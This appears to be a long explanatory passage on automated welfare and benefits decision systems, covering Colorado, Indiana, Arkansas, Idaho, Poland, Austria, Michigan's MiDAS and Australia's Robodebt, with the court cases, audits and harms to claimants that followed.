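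Zouridis and colleagues thought that designers had gained discretion since 2000. In their view, data analysts had gained a good deal too, because analysts choose which patterns to look for in the records, including patterns that might indicate fraud. Ministers and senior managers kept formal authority over both groups, but the researchers left open how much control this authority gave in practice.

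Front-line discretion has also survived better than the original theory implied. Zouridis and colleagues cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that officials in system-level bureaucracies still had room to interpret cases, but that the software hid it. For *Automation and discretion* (2021), De Boer and Raaphorst surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Inspectors who worked with automated support felt they had less discretion and enforced the rules more strictly, but the loss of discretion did not explain the strictness. They also gave more weight to the opinions of others, such as fellow inspectors, although the researchers had expected them to give less.

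### Colorado's incorrect rules

The Dutch housing aid software calculated correctly because its designers had translated the law correctly. Programmers in Colorado often translated the rules for benefits incorrectly. In 2004 the state introduced the Colorado Benefits Management System to work out who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. County officials entered the facts and approved the results.

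The law professor Danielle Citron obtained the state's notes on corrections to the software, and reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it between September 2004 and April 2007. The software refused Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer using income and asset limits that no law authorised. It rejected pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility", and it stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. It also wrongly gave some benefits, such as food stamps to students who did not work the 20 hours a week that federal law required. Food stamp applicants were asked whether they were beggars, and Citron could not find out whether a programmer or an official had thought of the question.

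Citron's count includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and corrected, and some mattered more than others. State auditors found at least one error in 72 percent of a sample of food stamp applications and 41 percent of a sample of Medicaid cases, though county staff may have caused some of the errors. Citron estimates that there were hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions in total.

Citron attributes the failure of the officials who approved the results to catch more of these errors partly to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. But many officials clearly knew the software was wrong, because they entered fictitious data to get around its errors. The state published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. The veterans' hospital doctors used a similar trick when they listed outpatients as awaiting admission, but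 here the agency itself told its staff how to do it. The programmers were also slow to make repairs. A newspaper reported the problem with cancer patients' Medicaid in May 2005, but they did not correct the rule until March 2007.

The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food stamps, and that a moderately complex application could take a county worker through 80 screens. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020), an advocacy group that had sued the state over delayed and wrongly reduced benefits, still found errors involving the state's computers, such as wrong deadlines for claimants to respond.

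### Technological due process

Citron used Colorado to argue that American administrative law had a gap. An agency owes a person notice and a hearing when it decides their case, and it normally has to publish a proposed general rule and let the public comment. A programmer who misreads the Medicaid rules effectively makes a new general rule without publication or public comment. The software then applies that rule to individuals, and a hearing may not reveal the mistake because the Colorado system kept no record of the rules behind each decision.

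An expert could examine the software, but courts would probably not require the state to pay for one. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), they weigh the value of an extra safeguard against its cost. If an expert costs $50,000 and the claimant stands to lose $3,000 in benefits, hiring the expert looks like a waste of money, even if the same mistake has cost another 10,000 people $3,000 each. Citron wanted courts to count the benefit to those people as well.

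She called her wider set of proposals technological due process. Systems should keep audit trails that record the facts and rules behind every step of a decision. Agencies should train hearing officers to recognise automation bias and require them to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's findings. Agencies should also publish the source code, let the public comment on the design, and leave decisions that need discretion to people. Independent policy experts should write test cases with known correct answers, and agencies should run them before launch and after every change in policy.

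The contractors in Colorado had not tested the system adequately, and better testing would probably have done more good there than publishing the code or keeping audit trails. Running a few fictional pregnant applicants through the system would have exposed the rule about approved facilities before it harmed real ones. Publishing the code would have helped only if somebody with the necessary skill had read it. Audit trails mainly help people who appeal. Citron noted that Australia had already embraced them, but they did not prevent its Robodebt scheme, in which the government used software to raise unlawful debts.

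Citron later thought the focus on procedure was too narrow. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) points out that legislators give agencies power because agencies are supposed to respond expertly to changing conditions. That reasoning is hard to apply to an agency that cannot explain its own software. Testing is also still needed. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a state agency that said its AI system had "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules. If that is accurate, there may be no written list of rules for an outsider to check.

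### Indiana's contract with IBM

Indiana automated the handling of welfare applications as well as the decisions on them. In late 2004 Governor Mitch Daniels, who called the state's welfare system the worst in America, began planning to let people apply online or through a call centre without meeting a caseworker. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM in December 2006. Under the contract, a group of companies led by IBM was to run central service and call centres, replace paper files with scanned documents, and help the state process applications centrally instead of in county offices.

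Indiana had taken the idea from Texas, where officials had hoped to cut 60 percent of their eligibility workers within two years. The Texan project was already in trouble. Citron reports that its failures caused children's Medicaid enrolment to fall by 29,000, and that Texas ended its contract with the companies in March 2007, three months after Indiana signed its own.

Indiana's system had problems from the start in its 12 pilot counties. Applications took too long, the call centres struggled, and staff failed to follow procedures. The state extended it anyway, eventually to 59 of 92 counties. It also expanded IBM's work 11 times, while a recession and floods brought in more applicants. In December 2008 Daniels called the new system "far better than what preceded it". Three months later his officials sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including long waits, inaccurate data, letters that never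 reached claimants and scanned documents in the wrong category.

Small clerical failures like these can cost people their benefits. If Rosa sent her payslips to a distant service centre under such a system and someone there put the scans in the wrong category, her file would contain no proof of her earnings, and no caseworker would remember receiving her payslips. In 2009 the federal agency that oversees Medicaid told Indiana that it was breaking federal rules. The agency had received numerous complaints, some about people who had wrongly lost coverage or been refused benefits without proper notice of their right to appeal, although *Goldberg v. Kelly* had required timely notice since 1970.

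The contract gave IBM less reason to be accurate than it appeared to. Its penalties for processing errors were to apply only once the new system covered the whole state, which never happened. IBM did pay damages for missing deadlines. In October 2009 the state announced that it was ending the contract, and returned eligibility decisions to local offices, with more face-to-face contact. The remote model continued to be used after this failure, however. Howe's *New Technologies, Old Rights* describes how American benefits agencies adopted new technology-based practices faster when the pandemic closed their offices, and kept them as standard practice after most offices reopened.

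Indiana and IBM sued each other in May 2010. Law360 (2012) reported that the trial judge, David Dreyer, found for IBM and awarded it $52 million, but said that "neither party deserves to win this case" and blamed both misguided government policy and corporate ambition. An appeals court disagreed in 2014. The court held that the contract's central purpose was to serve poor people in a way that complied with federal law, and that IBM had failed to do this, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court*.

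The state's Supreme Court also found against IBM in 2016, but for a narrower reason. The contract defined a serious breach and set standards for IBM's work, and IBM had failed by those standards. IBM could not blame the recession or the floods, because it had never used the contract's procedures for dealing with them. The trial court then awarded the state $128 million and credited IBM with $49.5 million for fees and equipment, so IBM owed about $78 million before interest (Indiana Supreme Court, 2019). The Supreme Court upheld the award and settled the remaining dispute about interest.

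The money went to the state. The claimants were not parties to the case, and since it concerned a breach of contract, the courts did not have to establish how many people had wrongly lost their benefits.

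## Formulas that set care hours and job support, from 2011

Colorado's software determined whether people qualified for benefits, while other governments adopted formulas that set how much help people got once they had qualified. These people were not accused of fraud and usually stayed in the programme, but for someone who cannot get out of bed alone, losing half of an aide's hours can be almost as bad as losing the benefit.

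### Arkansas home care

Arkansas uses Medicaid to pay aides who help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing, eating and using the toilet. Until 2016 a nurse assessed each person and decided how many hours of help they needed. The state then switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. A nurse still visited and asked more than 200 questions, but software used about 60 of the answers to put the person in one of 23 groups. Each group had a fixed number of weekly hours, and the nurse could not add any.

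People with nearly identical needs could be placed in different groups. A nurse who scored someone three instead of four on a few questions could cut that person's care by dozens of hours a month. Some answers were accurate but useless. One assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because his foot had been amputated.

Mistakes in the software came to light after people sued. A contractor had installed a version that ignored problems caused by diabetes. Programmers had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

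The state reduced care for Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, according to a federal court order published by Leagle. Ledgerwood and others also sued in the state courts, saying the algorithm had cut their hours by 43 percent on average. That figure covers only the plaintiffs, who had probably lost more than most. A judge temporarily stopped the cuts, and in November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order. According to the summary in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, the court agreed that the cuts would do irreparable harm and that the plaintiffs were likely to win. It also held that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals before suing.

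In May 2018 the judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the algorithm because it had been introduced without adequate public notice. The department responded with an emergency rule that allowed it to keep using the algorithm. Griffen held the department in contempt of court for "willful defiance", but the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the Supreme Court overturned this finding by five votes to two in April 2019. By then the state had replaced the algorithm with another assessment. The ruling against the algorithm fits Citron's argument that agencies use software to make new rules without public comment, but it did not settle whether the algorithm gave people enough care.

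### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho pays for care at home for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise be entitled to live in an institution. Each person gets an annual budget and draws up a plan for spending it. In July 2011 the state notified some people that it was reducing their budgets. Courthouse News quotes the plaintiffs' lawyer as saying that until they sued, officials "literally refused to show the formula to anyone".

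The lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, made the state disclose how it calculated the budgets. *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2012), from the US District Court for the District of Idaho, describes the process. An assessor met the person and usually a relative or guardian, then filled in a six-page form. For using the toilet, for example, the assessor chose between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". The software started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted money for each answer. One woman, K.C., had a budget that started at $24,477, fell by $3,191 because of her age and rose by $8,882 because of her living situation, before further adjustments.

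The software then compared the result with the person's budget for the previous year. If the two differed by more than 25 percent, the department used a low or high estimate instead. Its explanatory sheet gives the example of someone whose formula result is $40,800, with a low estimate of $24,000. If that person had $32,000 the year before, the formula's figure is 28 percent higher, so the department gives them the low estimate. Officials presumably wanted to prevent sudden changes, but in this example the person's budget falls by $8,000 instead of rising by $8,800. Someone with the same needs who had $33,000 the year before would get the full $40,800.

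People who lost money could not tell why. K.S., one of the plaintiffs, had her budget cut by $8,668 although her condition appeared unchanged. The judge compared her forms for the two years and could not find the reason either. The department said that explaining its decisions would take two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and perhaps a new database costing millions. A former assessor said that listing what had changed for a person and why would take her half an hour at most. The judge rejected the department's notice, and an appeals court agreed with him in 2015.

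In March 2016 he ruled on the formula itself, in the same court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). The department had started with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and others were incomplete or absurd, including one with a budget of $24 million. The analysts loaded 998 records into their statistical software, which could use only 733, about a fifth of the original number. The court put the loss at 66 percent, apparently without counting the first 1,300.

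The department replied that the remaining sample was large enough. But a large sample does not help if the missing records differ from the others, and the department's own analyst had found that one region was substantially underrepresented. The judge also thought that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones and that quality control was poor. The ACLU, which represented the plaintiffs, says its experts also found fundamental statistical flaws in how the state had built the formula. The state's expert disagreed about how to fix the formula, and the judge did not resolve that dispute.

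Department staff estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 percent of the roughly 3,600 participants (360 to 540 people) too small a budget, but the department had never checked this estimate. Until it abolished a process called reconsideration, an official would review a budget on request, and 62 percent of these reviews led to an increase. People with inadequate budgets had the most reason to ask, so that figure can't be applied to all budgets, but the reviews show that errors were common enough to need a good way of correcting them.

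The appeals process was not a good way to challenge a budget. An official could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, and neither the legislature nor the department had defined the phrase. People who lost the first review got no reasons. At the later hearing, the hearing officer had no power to change a budget. Appellants could not use the assessor's completed scoring booklet as evidence because its publisher objected to copying, although a difference of a few points in the score could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and a service coordinator said that none of her clients could prepare an appeal without a lot of help.

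The judge held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, in violation of due process. He ordered the department to improve it with the plaintiffs' lawyers and test it regularly. The department also had to define "health and safety", give reasons, let people use the booklet and make sure each person who appealed had someone competent to help.

The case also suggests a way round a problem Citron raised, that no single claimant can justify the cost of expert evidence. The plaintiffs sued on behalf of everyone in the programme, so one investigation of the formula served thousands of people. The judge made the state pay $400,234 of their legal fees, including the cost of that investigation.

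The parties later agreed on a written health and safety standard, clearer notices and copies of the scoring booklet (National Law Review, *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*). But the state chose a replacement assessment whose publisher did not allow Medicaid recipients to see the manual. A federal magistrate ruled in 2023 that keeping the manual from people throughout their appeals "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho (2023) reported. The state had to disclose it on request or find another assessment (Lutz, 2023, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*).

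### Profiling the unemployed in Poland and Austria

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. An official at the local job centre asked each person 24 questions, and software scored how far they were from the labour market and how ready they were to work. The scores took account of factors including sex, age, disability, education and time out of work. People did not learn how many points each answer was worth, and they could not formally appeal against their profile.

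A person's profile limited what the job centre could offer them. The first profile was for people who needed little more than job offers. People with the second could get training, internships and subsidised jobs. The third was for those furthest from work, who could get only a narrow set of programmes, which some job centres did not run. Someone with a disability and few qualifications might therefore be unable to get the training that would have made them employable.

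Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system, and in June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it. The government had set out what personal data the job centres could use in a ministerial regulation, but the constitution required an act of parliament. The tribunal did not decide whether the profiles were accurate or fair. Parliament abolished the profiles in 2019.

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, was planning a similar system. In *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, Bachberger-Strolz traces the idea to around 2015, when unemployment was rising faster than the budget for helping people back to work. The system, known as AMAS, estimated a person's chance of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period. A 2023 judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (*Ro 2021/04/0010-11*), lists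 the inputs: age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, previous career, the regional labour market and time registered with the AMS. The model did not include motivation, debt, addiction or housing.

The formula put people in the high group if they had at least a 66 percent chance of three months' work in the next seven months. The low group was for people with less than a 25 percent chance of six months' work in the next two years. Everyone else was in the middle group.

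Unlike Poland, Austria published an example of its formula early on, in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, by Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018). The coefficients, which change the logarithm of the odds of finding work, were −0.14 for women, −0.70 for people aged 50 or over, −0.67 for people with a health impairment and −0.15 for people with care duties, which the model counted only for women. For someone who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance, being a woman lowers the estimate to about 47 percent, care duties alone would lower it to about 46 percent, a health impairment lowers it to about 34 percent and being 50 or over lowers it to about 33 percent. A person's employment history had the strongest influence overall.

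Many people were understandably offended that a public agency gave women lower scores. The model was estimating how employers would treat people, and an agency that ignores discrimination may fail to see who needs help. Whether a lower score does harm depends on how the agency uses it. The AMS wanted to spend most on the middle group, so a lower score would have helped a woman if it moved her from the high group to the middle, and harmed her if it moved her from the middle to the low group. According to PPC Land, people in the low group would have had access to 90 to 95 percent of support measures, but not to expensive specialist training. The AMS also planned to have outside organisations provide the low group's intensive support, so that its own advisers had more time for the middle group and for finding people jobs.

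### The Austrian court cases

The AMS planned to make the system compulsory for advisers in January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it in August 2020. In its training slides, the AMS (2020) called the score a "second opinion" and said that advisers made the decisions, with a few exceptions such as young people, whom a fixed rule classified. The authority thought that advisers might simply adopt the score, and that the AMS had no adequate legal basis for calculating one.

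EU data protection law generally prohibits decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a bank relies heavily on it. Two weeks later the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied this reasoning to AMAS. It held that leaving the final decision to advisers did not necessarily make the system lawful, because the score might still largely determine which group a person was in. It accepted that the AMS could use people's data to assess their prospects, but found that the agency's governing act did not permit it to make automated decisions about them. It sent the case back to a lower court to establish how much the score would matter in practice.

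On 1 September 2025 the lower court ruled for the AMS. According to PPC Land, the court found that advisers had to interview people before assessing them and sometimes had to depart from the score. The software could not overwrite advisers' corrections, and managers monitored whether they were making any. The court saw no sign that advisers would treat the score as decisive. It was judging the training and safeguards for a system that had only run as a pilot. In Poland, officials could also correct the software, but they changed fewer than one profile in a hundred.

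The AMS's court victory came too late to save the system. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the ban had forced it to delete everything connected with AMAS in 2020, losing almost all of the investment of about 2.5 million euros. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said that it would not revive the system and that one would probably use AI today. The data protection authority could still file an extraordinary appeal, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), but the system no longer exists.

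### Australia's online employment services

Australia planned to do without advisers for most unemployed people. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?* (Considine, McGann and colleagues, 2022) described the plan shortly before its national launch in July 2022. A statistical tool estimates each person's risk of long-term unemployment. People it rates as ready for work use a website and an app, while those with the most complex problems still see an adviser.

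The website offers job searches and training, and also checks whether people are meeting the government's conditions for their benefits. Software writes each person's job plan using fixed rules. If people don't report that they have followed their plan, the software gives them demerit points, and enough points lead to a penalty.

Considine and colleagues take the advantages seriously. Someone with a part-time job or a small child no longer has to travel to an appointment and risk a penalty for missing it. Migrants may be able to use the service in their own language, and the many people who find job centres humiliating can avoid them. But an adviser can notice that someone's plan makes no sense because her mother has just gone into hospital, while software can take account of this only if its designers provided for it.

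In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the government had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of nearly 1,000 people under its penalty system, which also covers people with advisers. In 2022 Parliament had given officials discretion over whether to cancel benefits, but the software kept cancelling them automatically.

### The agencies' case for formulas

The agencies had reasonable grounds for wanting formulas. Two people with the same needs could get different amounts of help depending on which nurse or adviser they saw. Money was also limited, so generosity to one person could leave less for another.

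The courts largely accepted the argument about money. The Idaho judge refused to rule that every cut made for budgetary reasons unlawfully puts disabled people at risk of going into an institution, and wrote that "no state entitlement comes without budgetary limitations". Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed that finding people work efficiently was a substantial public interest. None of the rulings in Arkansas, Idaho, Poland or Austria banned formulas altogether.

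The argument about consistency was weaker in Idaho. The formula gave the same result for the same answers, but assessors still had to supply them, and they copied scores by hand from a long booklet onto several worksheets. The 25 percent rule could also give two people with the same needs very different budgets. The ACLU says the state's own tests had found differences between regions that nobody could explain.

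Idaho's officials pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget. The judge replied that hundreds of people could still have too little. A formula can get the total roughly right and still distribute the money badly, so an agency that uses one needs to set aside some money and staff time for people it fits poorly. Idaho had done this through reconsideration, which it then abolished.

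None of these courts compared a formula's errors with those of the officials it replaced, so the agencies may have been right that the officials did worse. Idaho could have tested this fairly cheaply by asking experienced care managers to set budgets for a few hundred people without seeing the formula's figures.

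## Automatic debt and fraud notices in Michigan and Australia, from 2013

The formulas in Arkansas and Idaho cut people's future help. Michigan and Australia used software to review benefits that people had already received, sometimes years earlier, and demand repayment, and Michigan also accused people of fraud. Both governments compared benefit records with wage records, and both counted it against people if they did not answer a letter or an online message.

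### How MiDAS reached a finding of fraud

People claiming unemployment benefit in Michigan have to report any wages they earn each week. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began checking these reports with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which combined data matching with a rule engine. A federal judge, Lawson (2020), gave the fullest account of the system in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* and called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

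The software looked for discrepancies between the wages an employer had paid and what the claimant had told the agency. Staff could also open a case, for example when a former employer said the claimant had resigned. MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire and gave them ten days to reply online or fourteen by post. The agency did not tell claimants why it suspected them, according to vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, though one yes-or-no question asked whether they had intentionally given false information.

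Under its rules, the agency treated anyone who missed the deadline as having committed deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even when the person replying said that any mistake was unintentional. MiDAS, which usually made its findings at night, could not determine what a person had intended.

Claimants then received two notices with the same title and form number. One gave a reason for the overpayment and the other accused them of deception, but neither explained why the agency thought they had acted deliberately. They had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If they did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for the full sum with interest. If they still did not pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

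The agency billed Khadija Cole for more than $23,000. It said she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014, and that it had overpaid her $362 in each of those 13 weeks. The overpayments came to $4,706, and the agency added a penalty of $18,824. Such uniform wages suggest that someone had divided a total for the whole period evenly across the weeks, a practice called income spreading. Cole said she knew nothing about the case until a statement of debt arrived in 2016. She later admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency while she was bankrupt, so she may have owed some of the money, but the agency's figures don't show what she earned in any particular week.

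People who reported their income honestly could also be accused of fraud. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment and reported that as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she actually earned each week. The figures did not match, and MiDAS found fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the reason for the accusation only at the end.

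Many people never saw the questionnaire, because the agency sent it to an old address or posted it in an online account that they no longer had reason to check. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013, and her questionnaire appeared online in May 2014. She did not answer, and a year later MiDAS produced a bill that included $28,380 in penalties. Cahoo admitted to deleting some of the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread, which was careless but was not evidence that she had lied about why she left her job.

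### Michigan counts its mistakes

Michigan Public (2016) reported that the state's auditor general found in 2016 that only 8 percent of the fraud findings had been upheld on appeal. People who appeal probably have better cases than most. The agency had switched off the automatic findings in August 2015 and then began to review them. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent.

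That became the best-known fact about MiDAS, but the agency later reviewed the other cases and found a lower rate. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that also involved staff. It began refunding $20.8 million.

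A reversal meant that the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud. The agency said that most of these people had still received money they were not entitled to, but by mistake. Someone overpaid by $1,000 owed $1,000 if it was a mistake and $5,000 if it was fraud.

Other people may not have been overpaid. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals among the cases that staff had worked on. In 72 percent of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor disallowed this averaging. From then on, the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers were often reluctant to provide.

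This comes close to an experiment on the burden of proof, because nobody had learned anything new about these people's wages. Previously, they had to show that they had not worked in a given week. Once the agency had to show that they had, thousands of its findings failed. Some of these people may have been working while they claimed, and the agency lost those cases because it could not prove that they were.

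The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives the usual estimate that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people. This figure seems to come from spring 2017, when the agency was still reviewing about 50,000 cases involving roughly 40,000 people, and it includes people whose fraud findings the agency later confirmed. The final review covered 49,910 people. Its percentages imply that the agency reversed about 44,000 cases, which would be some 35,000 people at the average number of cases per person. The usual estimate is therefore somewhat too high, but not by enough to change the overall assessment of MiDAS.

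### The Bauserman case

Grant Bauserman collected benefits for six months after leaving a manufacturing company. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He appealed online within the time limit, and the state's hearing office sent the case back to the agency. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before it had considered his documents. In September it concluded that he had been eligible all along and returned the money.

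Bauserman and others sued the state for taking their property without proper notice or a hearing. An appeals court held in 2017 that they had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court revived Bauserman's claim, ruling that the time limit ran from when the agency first took a person's property. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the court's seven justices held that people can claim damages from the state for violating its constitution if they have no other adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an older test, which let courts award damages after weighing several factors, and thought Bauserman's claim failed it.

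Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings had stopped, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The plaintiffs' lawyers, in Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, put the number of people sharing the money at just over 3,000, a small fraction of those whose findings the agency had reversed. Michigan has also banned by law fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer. The state had removed the agency's director from her post in January 2017 and moved her to "special projects", the Associated Press (2017) reported.

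### Robodebt and the number 26

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to November 2019. The department paid benefits, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy.

Australia calculates unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight. Claimants report their earnings for each fortnight, and their benefit falls as those earnings rise above a certain amount. The tax office had figures for their annual pay. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme combined these records. The software divided a person's annual pay by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department asked the person for evidence that they had not under-reported their earnings.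 If they did not provide it, the department assumed that they had earned the average, recalculated their benefit and demanded the difference.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, with no earnings. She reports everything correctly. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight.

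| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What the software assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | Not on benefit | A$50 |
| Debt | None | A$450 |

The A$450 is half of the A$900 she supposedly earned above the first A$100. Over 13 fortnights the department claims A$5,850, nine tenths of the benefit she received, although she owes nothing.

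Deanna Amato similarly worked full-time for the first six months of a tax year, then stopped to study and claimed a student allowance. Australian tax years begin in July and academic years around January, so averaging was especially likely to misrepresent students' earnings.

Someone in this position could clear herself by showing when she had earned the money. But the scheme covered earnings as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so she might need payslips from a job she had left five years before. A lawyer quoted in the law society journal LSJ said that the system had "effectively shifted the onus" of proof from the government to recipients. When people did not reply, Michigan treated a discrepancy as fraud, and the Australian department treated a calculation based on average income as proof of a debt. The department then took money from people's later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts,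 or sent private debt collectors after them.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) approved the first settlement of a class action over the scheme and declared that such debts were invalid if the government had relied only on averaged tax data. He did not rule out averaging where there was evidence that the person had earned at a steady rate.

Few people with earnings on these benefits had a stable income. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford examined government data for 2010 to 2019 in his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). In a summary for Austaxpolicy, he says that among recipients with earnings, income was stable over the year for fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments, about 5 percent of those on the main unemployment benefit, and between 5 and 10 percent of those on parenting payments. Of the others,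 more than 90 percent had periods when their income differed from their average by more than A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80 percent had periods when it differed by more than A$200.

Whiteford notes that governments had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage claimants to take casual and part-time work. Averaging then penalised people for the irregular earnings that such work produces. His figures show that the assumption behind the scheme was nearly always false. They cannot show how many people owed nothing, because someone with irregular earnings may also have failed to report some of them.

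### Warnings from lawyers, tribunals and the press

In 2014, before Robodebt began, the Department of Social Services obtained legal advice that using averaged income to calculate benefits might be inconsistent with the law. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that the social services minister, Scott Morrison, was also told in a February 2015 memo that the plan would require legislation. He authorised officials to develop it further. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal difficulty, and the committee approved it.

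According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the omission began when Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told officials at Social Services that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that averaging would be central to it. The officials had opposed averaging, but then dropped their objection.

By the end of 2016 the press was reporting that the debts were inaccurate and possibly unlawful. Whiteford wrote an article about averaging in 2017, and recalls thinking that the government "couldn't possibly have done that". In January 2017 the department paused the scheme and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, knew by then that Human Services had broken its promise not to use averaging. The anti-corruption commission found that she intentionally misled the Ombudsman by supporting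 the claim that the scheme was lawful. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and the department resumed sending debt notices.

Some people fared better by challenging their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the second settlement, says in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the tribunal rejected averaging in many decisions, but the government kept using it. As in Rosa's case, each ruling settled only one person's debt.

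Amato took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, and the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. In September the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November, and in 2020 it decided to cancel all debts based on averages and refund what people had paid.

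### The people who received the debts

Jenny Miller's son Rhys Cauzzo and Kath Madgwick's son Jarrad both died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices, as SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reports. Beach refers to "many documented cases" of deaths connected to the debts. Nobody has established a total, which would be hard to do because people on benefits often have other troubles and a debt may be one of several causes. The 2026 settlement allows for this with a test of whether the debt materially contributed to a death, even if it was not the only cause.

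The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description the prime minister repeated that day (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). It also said the scheme had made many people feel like criminals and traumatised them "on the off-chance they might owe money".

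Holmes was struck by how little interest officials had taken in whether the scheme was legal, and by how far they would go to please ministers who wanted savings. According to the summary in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, she found "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the legal problem hidden. She also criticised the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner and the office that supervises government lawyers, none of which had hindered the scheme. Her report's 57 recommendations included requiring cabinet proposals to state whether they need new legislation and to include the legal advice. Compensation came through the courts. SBS reported that Holmes thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and preferred to raise benefit rates for everyone.

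### How many people, and how much money

Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The claims averaged about A$4,100 per person. About 52,000 people had paid nothing, and about A$1 billion of the total had not been collected.

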